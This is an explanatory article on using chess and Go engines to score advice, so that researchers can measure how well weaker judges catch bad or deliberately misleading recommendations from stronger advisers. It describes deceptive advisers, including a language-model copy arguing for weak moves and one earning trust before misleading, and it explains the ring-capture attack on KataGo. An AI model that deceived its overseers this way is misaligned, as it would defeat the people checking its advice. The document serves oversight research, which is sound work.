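# Chess and Go engines as a test of whether people and weaker AI systems can spot bad advice

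## How a chess or Go engine scores advice that a player cannot check

Chess and Go engines are programs that play these games and give a numerical score to any position on the board. The best of them are far stronger than any human. Researchers who study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have begun to use these engines to measure how often reviewers miss bad advice. A weaker reviewer, human or machine, who has to approve or reject a strong AI system's plan may not notice that the plan is flawed or was written to mislead. How often this happens is hard to find out, because nobody knows whether a plan is good until someone carries it out. A rejected plan is never carried out, so nobody learns whether rejecting it was a mistake.

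A chess or Go engine can immediately score a move correctly, or very nearly so. The test needs three parties of different strength. The judge is the player who has to move. The adviser plays better than the judge and recommends a move, but may be honest, mistaken or deceptive. The engine plays better than both and scores the recommendation, but the judge does not see the score. The experimenter therefore knows how good each piece of advice is before the judge decides, even when the judge could not find its faults.

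In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed training chess advisers much stronger than the player they serve, some to make that player win and some to make that player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind it had. They did not build this setup. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) built a test in which the chess engine Stockfish picks four candidate moves each turn, from the best to the worst, and scores them. Four copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro discuss the moves and vote without seeing the scores, and in some games one copy argues for a weak move on purpose. The deceiver is the same model as its judges, so it has no advantage in skill, and it too has to work out which of the four moves are bad.

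### What an engine computes

A position is the arrangement of the pieces and whose turn it is. Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply, and a sequence of moves by both players a line. A line is a small plan, such as "take the pawn, and when the knight takes back, give check." This plan commits the player to two steps and includes a forecast of the opponent's reply, and that forecast may be wrong.

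An engine has two main parts, an evaluation and a search. The evaluation gives a number to a position as it stands. The search tries the engine's moves, the opponent's replies, and so on, evaluates the positions at the ends of these lines, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game and usually more later, so a complete search can get only eight or perhaps ten plies deep, according to Stockfish's documentation. Stockfish gets much deeper by dropping most branches early and following forcing moves, such as checks, further than the rest. At a nominal depth of 50, it considers about one and a half moves per ply. As a result, it can take longer than a complete search to find a short checkmate.

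The engine can score moves it would never play. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess testbed for language models, uses Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in a position. An experimenter can therefore estimate how much any legal move an adviser recommends would lower the player's chance of winning, compared with the best move.

For Go, experimenters usually use KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself and evaluates positions with a neural network. Volunteers have contributed more than 106 million training games to its current public run, which began in November 2020. In the summer of 2026 the project moved to transformer networks, which are stronger than its earlier ones. Neither program is infallible. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) compared KataGo with an exact solver on endgame puzzles and found that it fell short of perfect play. When a score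 is in doubt, the experimenter can also play the position on to the end, which is called a playout.

### From a score to the cost of a move

Chess engines give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one pawn. A move's centipawn loss is the score of the engine's best move minus the move's own score. Advice with a loss of zero is therefore as good as the engine's own choice, and advice with a loss of 300 gives away the equivalent of a knight or bishop.

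How much such a loss matters depends on who is playing. Stockfish's developers now tie the scale to results between engines: +100 means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and zero means an almost certain draw. People make more mistakes, so their games are less settled. Lichess, a free chess site, uses a curve that it calibrated on games between strong amateurs and masters with ratings around 2300. It simplifies to

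W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

where c is the score in centipawns and W the chance of winning in percent. A level position gives 50 percent, +100 gives 59 and +300 gives 75.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, and this is why raw centipawns can mislead. A player who drops from 0 to −300 loses 25 percentage points of winning chance. A player who drops from +900 to +600 loses about 6, since the game was nearly won before and still is. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, accordingly define a blunder by winning chance: a move is a blunder if it lowers the player's chance by 10 percentage points or more. On the Lichess curve a loss of about 110 centipawns from a level position is enough. (They took their winning chances from a table of actual results on Lichess, so a borderline move could fall on the other side in their data.)

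A centipawn score also depends on the engine that produced it. Course notes from the University at Buffalo cite Stockfish as an example of an engine that used to score moderate advantages oddly high. If two studies used different engines or different versions of one engine, they may report the same average loss even though the advice was not equally bad.

KataGo reports two numbers for a Go position, the chance of winning and the expected margin in points. A margin of B+3.5 means that Black should win by about three and a half points. The two numbers usually move together, but gostonebase's *KataGo Win Rate & Score Explained* points out that a half-point lead can come with a winning chance above 95 percent if nothing on the board is left to fight over. The case that matters more for advice is a high expected margin with a low winning chance. A contributor to *Score mean versus probability*,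 a thread on a Go forum, imagines a player who wins by 50 points if an attack on a large group succeeds and loses by 2 if it fails. If the attack works one time in five, the average margin is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 2, or 8.4 points in the player's favour, but the player loses four games out of five. Scoring advice by margin would approve a move here that scoring by winning chance might reject, so an experimenter has to choose one of the two before the test begins.

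### How far the adviser is ahead of the judge

Players' strength has its own scale, the Elo rating. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1 and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800 points, the power of ten is 0.01 and E is about 0.99. Doubling the gap therefore cuts the weaker player's expected score from about nine points in a hundred games to about one.

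The formula can also be used to estimate a rating gap from game results. A player who scores 75 points in 100 games is estimated to be about 190 points stronger than the opponent, with a standard error of roughly 40. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, used the formula this way to rate chess engines that AI coding agents had written. The method fails when the gap is very large. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to rate their engine on the human scale, because some human would first have to take a handful of draws and wins from it.

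Acher and Jézéquel stress that ratings are only meaningful within the pool of players that produced them. An 1800 rating from matches between engines is not equivalent to an 1800 from human tournaments, so a skill gap computed across two pools could be far off. Within one pool, the gap is easy to vary because Stockfish can be set to play at roughly a chosen rating. A judge rated 1400 could receive advice from an 1800 adviser and then from a 2200 adviser, and Stockfish at full strength could score both.

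Using a weakened engine as the judge too would save the cost of human players, but it calls for caution because such an engine makes different mistakes from a weak human, even if it might lose about as often. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to various search depths and compared its choices with the moves of human players at different levels. Every version matched between 33 and 41 percent of the human moves, and every version agreed more with strong players than with weak ones. Their own program Maia, which learned from human games, matched 46 to 53 percent of human moves and could target a particular level.

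The Elo gap between judge and adviser predicts who would win a game between them, but not how much of the adviser's bad advice the judge would recognise, since checking a move may be much easier than finding it.

### A free queen that costs the game

Légal's trap, an old opening trap, shows how a judge's assessment of a move can differ from an engine's. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 d6 4.Nc3 Bg4 5.h3 Bh5, Black's bishop is attacking a white knight that shields the white queen. White moves the knight anyway, taking a pawn with 6.Nxe5, and Black's bishop can now take the queen.

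Suppose the adviser recommends that Black take it. The judge counts material in the usual way, with a queen worth nine pawns and a bishop worth three. Black has already lost a pawn, and now gains a queen and loses a bishop, which leaves Black five pawns ahead. The Lichess curve converts that lead (+500) to an 86 percent chance of winning, so the judge approves the advice.

White leaves the bishop alone and captures the pawn on f7 with its own bishop, giving check. The black king's only legal move is to e7, and White's other knight then moves to d5 and gives checkmate. The line is four plies long, counting the capture of the queen, so a judge who looks only two plies ahead thinks Black is winning, while an engine that searches all four finds the checkmate.

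Black had something better: take the knight on e5 with the other knight. After the exchanges that follow, White is a pawn up and the game goes on. Counting only that pawn, −100, Black's chance is about 41 percent. The advice to take the queen therefore cost some 41 percentage points, four times the threshold for a blunder. (Checkmate has no natural value in pawns, which is another reason to prefer winning chances.)

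A strong player knows this trap or quickly calculates it. The refutation would have to lie deeper to fool such a judge, but an engine can search systematically for traps with the same structure. *Using Stockfish to automatically find Tactics Puzzles*, a post on Lichess, compared Stockfish's score after a search of one to five plies with its score after 18 to 20. The short search stands in for the judge and the long one for the engine. A position counted as having a hidden tactic if the winning percentage was at least 20 points higher in the deep search. The method flagged 99.5 percent of 2,000 positions from the site's puzzle collection. Those positions were already known to be puzzles, so the figure does not show how often such disagreements occur in ordinary games. The method also raised many false alarms in endgames, which a short search evaluates badly even when there is no trick.

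A deceptive adviser would search for moves that look sound but turn out to be bad "a few moves down the road", as Miller and colleagues put it. Whether a move looks sound depends not only on how far ahead the problem lies but also on how people see the board, which is partly predictable. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a neural network to predict whether the next human move would be a blunder, given the position, the players' ratings and the clock. It was right 71.7 percent of the time on test data in which half the moves were blunders.

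### Three questions about the judge

Once an engine has scored the advice, an experimenter can measure how often the judge rejects bad advice. Most people who worry about oversight are thinking of this rate, but a judge can get a perfect result on it by rejecting all advice, and such a judge gains nothing from a stronger adviser. The experimenter therefore also has to measure how often the judge accepts good advice, and report the two rates together.

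A judge that plays the recommended move may have been persuaded, or it may have intended that move all along. Miller and colleagues suggest having the judge commit to a move before hearing the adviser, then allowing it only to keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. A switch then shows that the advice had an effect, and the engine's scores for the two moves show whether the new move is better.

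Centipawn loss measures the quality of a move and contains no information about the adviser's intent, so it cannot show whether the judge knows which adviser is honest. A deceptive adviser may recommend strong moves for half the game to earn trust. An honest adviser who is weaker than the engine will sometimes recommend a blunder, and a judge who rejects it is right about the move but would be wrong to call the adviser a liar. A judge might also identify the liar from the way it argues without understanding the position. The experimenter therefore has to assign the roles and keep a record of them. Le Mercier and colleagues also ran some games with a weak but honest player in place of the deceiver, which let them compare the damage from lies with the damage from bad chess.

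## How reliable an engine's score is as the right answer

An experimenter can check whether advice was good by looking up the position in an endgame table, having an engine search it deeply, or playing the game on to see who wins. A table gives the exact answer, but only for positions with few pieces. A deep search works for any position but gives an estimate. The result of one game is the weakest evidence, because later mistakes by either side can change it.

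### Endgame tables

An endgame table lists every arrangement of a given set of chess pieces and records whether the player to move wins, draws or loses if neither side makes a mistake. A program computes the table backwards from checkmate, which it marks as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. It repeats these steps until it can't label any more positions. The remaining positions are draws.

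Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. The seven-piece set dates from 2018, covers about 4.2 × 10^14 positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes. Lichess' February 2026 post *Op1* announced a partial table for eight pieces, which takes up another 63 tebibytes. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote until someone makes a capture. Only 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions are of this kind, but they make up about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

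The programmer behind the seven-piece tables, who posts as syzygy, wrote in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* in 2026 that the full eight-piece set would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes and that he did not expect it before the end of 2030. In a later post he reported computing the ending of four knights against two rooks in under six hours. Computing the full set now looked feasible to him, but storing and distributing the files remained a major problem. His counts of wins, draws and losses for that ending matched earlier counts by Marc Bourzutschky, who worked on the Lichess table, which is good evidence that both are right.

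An endgame table settles whether a position is won, drawn or lost, but not which of two winning moves is better. Many tables also record the distance to a win, but some count the moves to checkmate and others the moves to the next capture or promotion, and the two counts can favour different moves. A test of advice is therefore safer if it calls a move bad only when it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The experimenter also has to decide whether to apply the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, because some wins in the tables take longer than that. A table also doesn't show whether the judge could find the moves that have to follow.

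The main limitation is coverage. Légal's trap happens with nearly all 32 pieces on the board, and no table will help there.

### What a deep search estimates

Nobody has solved chess. There are roughly 10^43 possible positions, and the seven-piece tables cover less than one part in 10^28 of them. With perfect play, each of the remaining positions is also a win, a draw or a loss. A score of +40 centipawns is therefore a forecast of how the game is likely to go, and there is no exact centipawn value to check it against.

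An engine's scores become more consistent when it searches more positions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured this for Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network. Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.1 equals five percentage points of expected score. If the scores were exact, playing Leela's recommended move would hardly change them. The score changed by more than 0.1 in 32.9 percent of cases when Leela evaluated a single position without searching, in 2.6 percent when it searched 400 positions, and in 0.5 percent when it searched 3,200.

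Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, graded language models' moves with Stockfish 17.1 at a search depth of 30. They calculated the loss from each move by subtracting the score after it from the score before it, set negative losses to zero, and capped losses at 1,000 centipawns. They call the measure a heuristic and rely on averages over many positions.

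Setting negative losses to zero gives even flawless moves an average loss above zero. If the engine were exact, no move could raise the score, so a negative loss means there is an error in one of the two scores. For a flawless move, the formula removes errors that push the loss below zero but keeps errors that push it above. If the error in the difference between the scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centipawns, flawless play would show an average loss of about 4 centipawns. This hardly matters when the moves come from a weak language model, but it could make two strong advisers harder to compare.

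### What one game can show

Petrosian and Korchnoi, two of the best players of their time, drew an endgame in 1976 that the new eight-piece table shows as a win for White. Korchnoi won a similar endgame against Ponomariov in 2001. The table confirms that his position was winning, but both players made several errors. Someone who graded the earlier moves by these results would have been wrong about the first game and right about the second partly by luck.

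Engines make fewer mistakes than people, so a playout between engines is better evidence than a game between people. It still takes many playouts to detect a moderate difference. Suppose one move leaves a 50 percent chance of winning and another leaves 40 percent, a drop just large enough to count as a blunder. If we ignore draws, the experimenter needs about 200 games after each move for that difference to be twice its standard error. The engines also have to vary their play, because repeating the same game adds no evidence.

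The result of a playout also depends on which engines play it. If both overlook the same danger, neither will exploit it, and the results will match the mistaken score.

### An adviser as strong as the scoring engine

The experimenter counts the adviser's move as an error when the engine scores another move higher by a wide enough margin. This is reasonable if the engine is much better than the adviser. But suppose each picks a wrong move in 2 positions out of 100, and rarely in the same ones. They will disagree in about 4 positions, and the engine will be wrong in 2 of those. The experimenter would then report twice as many bad recommendations as there were. If the engine errs only a tenth as often as the adviser, about one in eleven reported errors will be false.

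If the adviser is the scoring engine itself, with the same settings, it gets a perfect score, mistakes included.

In practice, the scoring engine should be clearly stronger than the adviser. This is easy to arrange in chess, where the experimenter can weaken the adviser or give the scoring engine far more time. A match between the two shows whether the gap is large, although winning games is not quite the same skill as grading single moves.

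When the adviser is the strongest system available, the experimenter can test only positions in the endgame tables, or rerun the same engine with much more search than the adviser had. More search corrects many oversights, but it starts from the same evaluation, so both runs will share some errors. The remaining option is to look for contradictions in the scores.

### Finding errors without a stronger judge

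Fluri and colleagues start from rules that any set of correct answers must satisfy. For example, if two chess positions are mirror images with the colours swapped, the player to move must have the same chances in both. An engine that gives them very different scores is wrong about at least one. The experimenter can detect this error without knowing the right score or playing chess well.

They used four such rules:

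- Swapping the colours and mirroring the board should leave the score unchanged.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should also leave it unchanged, provided there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- If a player has only one legal move, the score should be the same before and after it.
- The score should stay nearly the same after the engine's own recommended move.

They had Leela search 400 positions per evaluation and tested it on 400,000 positions from master games. For rotations and reflections, they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces and no pawns, just beyond what the endgame tables cover. The figures below are the shares of positions in which the two scores differed by more than the stated amount.

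| Rule | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours swapped | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Board rotated or reflected | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Only one legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A difference of 0.25 is 12.5 percentage points of expected score, enough to make a sound move look like a blunder. The rate for rotated boards is high partly because it is based on the largest difference among several versions of each board, and partly because random positions are unlike those in Leela's training. But Leela also made serious errors in positions from real games. In one position from a master game, it gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

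Rare errors matter more if someone is looking for them. Fluri and colleagues tested a stronger version of Leela that searched 1,600 positions, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest contradictions. The algorithm found differences above 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of positions, compared with 0.05 percent for random sampling.

The results for Stockfish are more worrying for anyone who uses it to score advice. The researchers limited Stockfish 15.1 to about 81,000 positions per evaluation, which made it as strong as their version of Leela. Its scores for colour-swapped boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.9 percent of cases. An older version with evaluation rules written by people, given enough search to reach the same strength, did so in only 0.2 percent. Two engines of equal strength can therefore differ in how consistently they score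 positions. The rates for Stockfish and Leela are not comparable, because Stockfish's scores reach the ends of the scale sooner. Experiments normally give Stockfish much more search, which should reduce the contradictions.

An engine can pass these checks and still give a wrong score, because it may make the same mistake on a board and on its mirror image. When the two scores do contradict each other, the check doesn't show which one is wrong.

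The method also works where no engine exists. The same researchers asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two probabilities should add up to one, but their sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9 percent of cases. Prompting the model to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9 percent, but contradictions between its answers to differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. A system can apparently improve on one check without becoming more consistent in general.

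### How weak players beat KataGo

The genetic algorithm looked for single boards that Leela misjudged. In Go, researchers have trained whole programs to lead KataGo into such positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but could not see the network's weights. The program loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting far above human level. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

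In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacking program builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo misses several chances to save the ring. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo has irreversibly lost.

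One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the games and then won in the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. Other people have since used the method against four other strong Go programs, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacking program soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again, although less often. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then attacked later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other was a new Go program built on a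 vision transformer, a different type of neural network from the one KataGo used at the time.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games lost to the attacker | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
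| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

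Each row reports a newly trained or retrained attacker, so the table does not show that KataGo became weaker between May and December 2023. The defences made attacks harder, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But every defended program lost to a new variation on the ring, and a human expert could reproduce several of these attacks. The variations look much alike to a person, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others.

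Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, but the result for the vision transformer suggests that this change alone would not remove the problem.

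### Using a Go engine to score advice

KataGo's score can be wrong where a much weaker player is right. For example, it may rate a move as excellent even though the move helps to complete a ring of stones that is doomed to be captured. If an adviser recommends that move, an experiment that treats KataGo's score as the right answer will record a false alarm when a judge who knows about such rings rejects it, and will credit a judge who accepts it with taking good advice.

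Such positions seem to be rare in ordinary games. Go players had used KataGo for analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. If the advice comes from a weakened engine that makes ordinary mistakes, KataGo's scores are probably good enough. The risk is greater when an adviser is trained to make the player lose while KataGo scores the recommended moves as good, because training will tend to find any flaw in KataGo's evaluation that allows this.

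A second Go engine is only a partial safeguard, since the ring attack works against several of them, but the weakness differs between engines. Without retraining, the program that beat KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. A sudden collapse in the score is a more useful warning. If KataGo gives a player a 99 percent chance of winning and the player follows KataGo's recommendations, that chance should not fall to almost nothing a few moves later. When it does, the experimenter should rescore the earlier advice or drop the game from the data.

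### Checks before trusting a score

In chess, Leela and Stockfish are useful to compare because they search and evaluate positions differently. If both score a move as bad, the score is unlikely to be due to an error peculiar to one of them. Where they disagree, the experimenter can calculate the judge's results twice, counting the disputed moves first as good and then as bad. If the conclusion changes, the scores are not reliable enough to support it.

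Scoring each move at several search depths shows whether the score has settled. Suppose a recommended move loses 120 centipawns at depth 20, 60 at depth 30 and 15 at depth 40. The shallower searches missed something in the move's favour, so calling it bad advice would be a mistake. If the loss instead grows from 120 to 180 and then to 310, the evidence against the move is getting stronger. The experimenter can also measure the engine's error rate by having it score seven-piece positions without access to the endgame tables and counting how often it gets the result wrong, though the rate may differ with more pieces on the board.

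The last safeguard is a margin below which two moves count as equal. Pleiss and colleagues treat a move that loses less than 10 centipawns as equal to the engine's choice. On the Lichess curve, 10 centipawns from a level position is worth slightly less than one percentage point of winning chance, which is too little to call a recommendation bad. A cautious experimenter could count moves within that margin as good and only losses above the blunder threshold of about 110 centipawns as bad, leaving out everything in between. Small scoring errors would then almost never make good advice count as bad. However, the test would no longer cover slightly harmful advice, which a careful deceiver might prefer to give.

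## Measuring whether a judge detects bad advice

The experimenter labels each recommendation as good or bad, then calculates two rates from the judge's responses. The detection rate is the share of bad recommendations that the judge rejects or flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good recommendations that the judge rejects or flags.

Suppose an adviser makes 40 recommendations, 4 of them bad, and the judge flags 3 of the bad ones and 6 of the 36 good ones. The detection rate is 75 percent and the false alarm rate is about 17 percent, but only 3 of the 9 flags are correct. That proportion depends heavily on how common bad advice is. If 1 recommendation in 100 were bad and the judge kept the same two rates, only about 1 flag in 23 would be correct. If half were bad, about 4 flags in 5 would be correct.

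### Telling skill from suspicion

A judge can detect more bad advice by becoming more suspicious, but will also raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems.

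The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the judge. The amounts vary along a bell curve for good advice and along another of the same width for bad advice, with a higher average for the bad. The judge flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

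d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. In the example, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.167) is −0.97, so their difference, d′, is about 1.64. Someone who flags advice at random has a d′ of zero, however often they flag it.

If two judges both have a d′ of 1.64, one who raises false alarms on 5 percent of good advice will catch half of the bad advice, and one who raises them on 50 percent will catch 95 percent. Comparing only their detection rates would make the second judge seem far better, although the two are equally able. Pooling their answers before calculating d′ gives 1.20, which is lower than the true value for either judge. Calculating d′ for each judge and then averaging avoids this error.

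How suspicious should a judge be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard answer. The judge should flag a recommendation if the suspicion it arouses is at least β times as likely to come from bad advice as from good, where

β = (share of good advice / share of bad advice) × (stake on good advice / stake on bad advice)

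and the stake is the value of a correct decision plus the cost of a wrong one. Nine recommendations in ten are good in the example. With equal stakes, β is therefore 9, and the best threshold for this judge catches only 30 percent of the bad advice, with false alarms on under 2 percent of the good. If decisions about bad advice matter nine times as much, β falls to 1, and the best threshold catches 79 percent with 21 percent false alarms. A low detection rate can therefore be a sensible response to an adviser who is usually right.

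Four bad recommendations are too few to measure any of this well. The standard error of d′ in the example is about 0.7, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.2 and 3.1. Ten times as many recommendations of each kind would cut the standard error to about 0.23. If the judge had caught all four, d′ would have been infinite. The usual correction avoids this by adding one half to the number of flags and one to the number of recommendations before calculating each rate. It gives a d′ of 1.46 for the example, 2.21 if the judge catches all four and 0.93 if the judge catches two.

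The choice of good advice matters too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a person cannot succeed by objecting to whatever looks odd. Chess has plenty of sound moves that look like blunders, such as White's queen offer in Légal's trap. A judge who rejects that move has raised a false alarm, and a test with only ordinary-looking good moves would not reveal this weakness.

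### When an 80 percent detection rate is poor

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used the same theory to analyse more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they rejected its advice 80 percent of the time. When they disagreed and the AI was right, they still rejected it 66 percent of the time. Those two rates give a d′ of only about 0.43. People mostly stuck to their first answer. (Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as the "hit", the reverse of the definition here, but d′ comes out the same either way.)

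Even the 80 percent figure overstates how often people rejected wrong advice, because it leaves out wrong advice that matched the person's own mistake. The AI gave a wrong answer in 23 percent of all cases, and people disagreed with that wrong answer in only 13 percent of all cases. If they kept their answer whenever the AI agreed with them, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, they rejected roughly 45 percent of all wrong advice. In chess, the judge and adviser can also make the same mistake by overlooking the same reply. An experiment can count these cases separately by asking the judge to commit to a move before seeing the advice.

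### What to compare the judge with

A detection rate alone doesn't show whether the advice changed what the judge did. To measure that, the experimenter also needs judges of the same strength to play the same positions without advice. Suppose 35 percent of players take the queen in Légal's trap after an adviser recommends it, and 30 percent take it without advice. The adviser has then persuaded very few people, because most of the players who took the queen would have taken it anyway.

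Two further comparisons require no extra players. The engine can calculate how well the judge would have done by always following the advice, or by always ignoring it and playing the move chosen beforehand. If the judge's gains came from a good adviser and not from checking the advice, always following would have done about as well or better. The second comparison identifies judges who avoid bad advice only by rejecting nearly everything, since their results will be close to those of always ignoring it. The always-ignore result can differ from the no-advice result, because people who expect help may think less carefully about their own move.

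In the example with 40 recommendations, always following the advice produces 36 good moves. Suppose the judge's own moves are good 60% of the time, both overall and in the positions where the judge flags the advice. The judge accepts 31 recommendations, 30 of them good, and plays an independent move in the other nine positions, where an average of 5.4 moves will be good. The average total is 35.4 good moves, slightly fewer than the 36 from always following the advice.

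However, counting good moves treats all mistakes alike. Suppose following a bad recommendation lowers the chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and each of the judge's own mistakes lowers it by 15. Over the 40 positions, a judge who always follows the advice loses 160 points, one who always ignores it loses 240, and the judge who checks it loses 94. Whether checking was worthwhile depends on how harmful the bad advice was, so an experiment should report lost winning chances as well as the two rates.

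In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the better of two strategies, always following the advice or always ignoring it, as the baseline a judge has to beat. The top of their scale is an ideal judge who makes the best use of the available information. In chess, the board contains everything needed to compare two moves, so this ideal judge would always pick the better one, which the engine can identify.

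A judge's errors can be divided into those that come from how often the judge takes advice and those that come from when. Suppose a judge and an adviser disagree in 20 positions, and the adviser has the better move in 14. An ideal judge would choose correctly all 20 times. A real judge takes the advice 10 times and is right to do so 8 times. In the other 10 positions, the judge's own move is better 4 times, which makes 12 correct choices in total. A judge who also took advice 10 times, but only when the adviser's move was better, would have made 16. Four of the eight errors therefore come from taking too little advice, and the other four from taking it in the wrong positions. Telling the judge how reliable the adviser is might reduce the first kind of error, but reducing the second requires a better understanding of the positions.

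The last comparison is with an honest but weak adviser. Without it, an experimenter may conclude that lies misled the judge when any sufficiently bad recommendation would have done the same. In the games that Le Mercier and colleagues ran, the weak adviser did less damage than the deceiver. For a fair comparison, the two advisers' bad moves should be equally harmful and equally common. The simplest way to ensure this is for both to recommend the same moves and differ only in their arguments. The experimenter should also ask the judge directly which adviser is honest, because in one informal game the player won but still answered incorrectly.

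### A simpler baseline without lies or arguments

A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposed that, before studying deception, researchers test whether a player can tell which of two engines is stronger from the moves they recommend. The player would first play games with advice from an engine about as strong as they are, to establish a rating for player and engine together, and then repeat this with progressively stronger engines. The player would then receive advice from two engines at once without knowing which was stronger. In one version, the player would see only each engine's top moves and scores. In another, they could also see the lines of play behind those moves, and in a third, they could use the engines freely, even making them play each other.

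If the player can tell the engines apart, the combined rating should come close to the rating with the better engine alone. If the player can only guess, the combined rating depends on how chess games are won and lost. The proposal considers that every move might be a small contest in which the stronger engine does slightly better on average, or that most moves might make no difference and a few errors decide the game.

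The proposal includes a rough calculation for the first picture. Ratings run from about 800 for a weak player to 3500 for the best engines. A gap of 300 points is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, since the stronger one scores about 85 percent, so the range contains about ten distinguishable levels. The calculation treats a game as 30 independent contests, one per move. Over 30 moves, the stronger player's advantage grows to 30 times its size on a single move, but the random variation grows only by the square root of 30, about 5.5. A single move therefore separates players 5.5 times less clearly than a whole game, and the ten levels shrink to fewer than two. With a gap of 300 points, the stronger player would win a single-move contest only about 57 percent of the time, so a judge who looked at one recommendation would learn almost nothing about who had made it.

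If rare errors decide games, most recommendations still don't show which engine is better, but at a critical moment the difference may be almost as clear as after a whole game. Guessing would also hurt a player's results more. Suppose the weaker engine makes an average of two decisive errors per game, at random moments, and the stronger one makes none. A player who always follows the weaker engine avoids such errors in about 14 percent of games. One who picks an engine at random for each move avoids them in about 37 percent, well below the midpoint between 14 and 100. If many small contests decided games instead, random picking would land near the midpoint.

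The commenter wondered whether players might side with the weaker engine because it agrees with them more often, and whether they could only guess once the engines were strong enough. Another useful question is whether engines rated 1800 and 2100 are easier to tell apart than engines rated 2700 and 3300. The test is only a proposal. Its author did not plan to run it and doubted that any result would change people's minds about more important questions.

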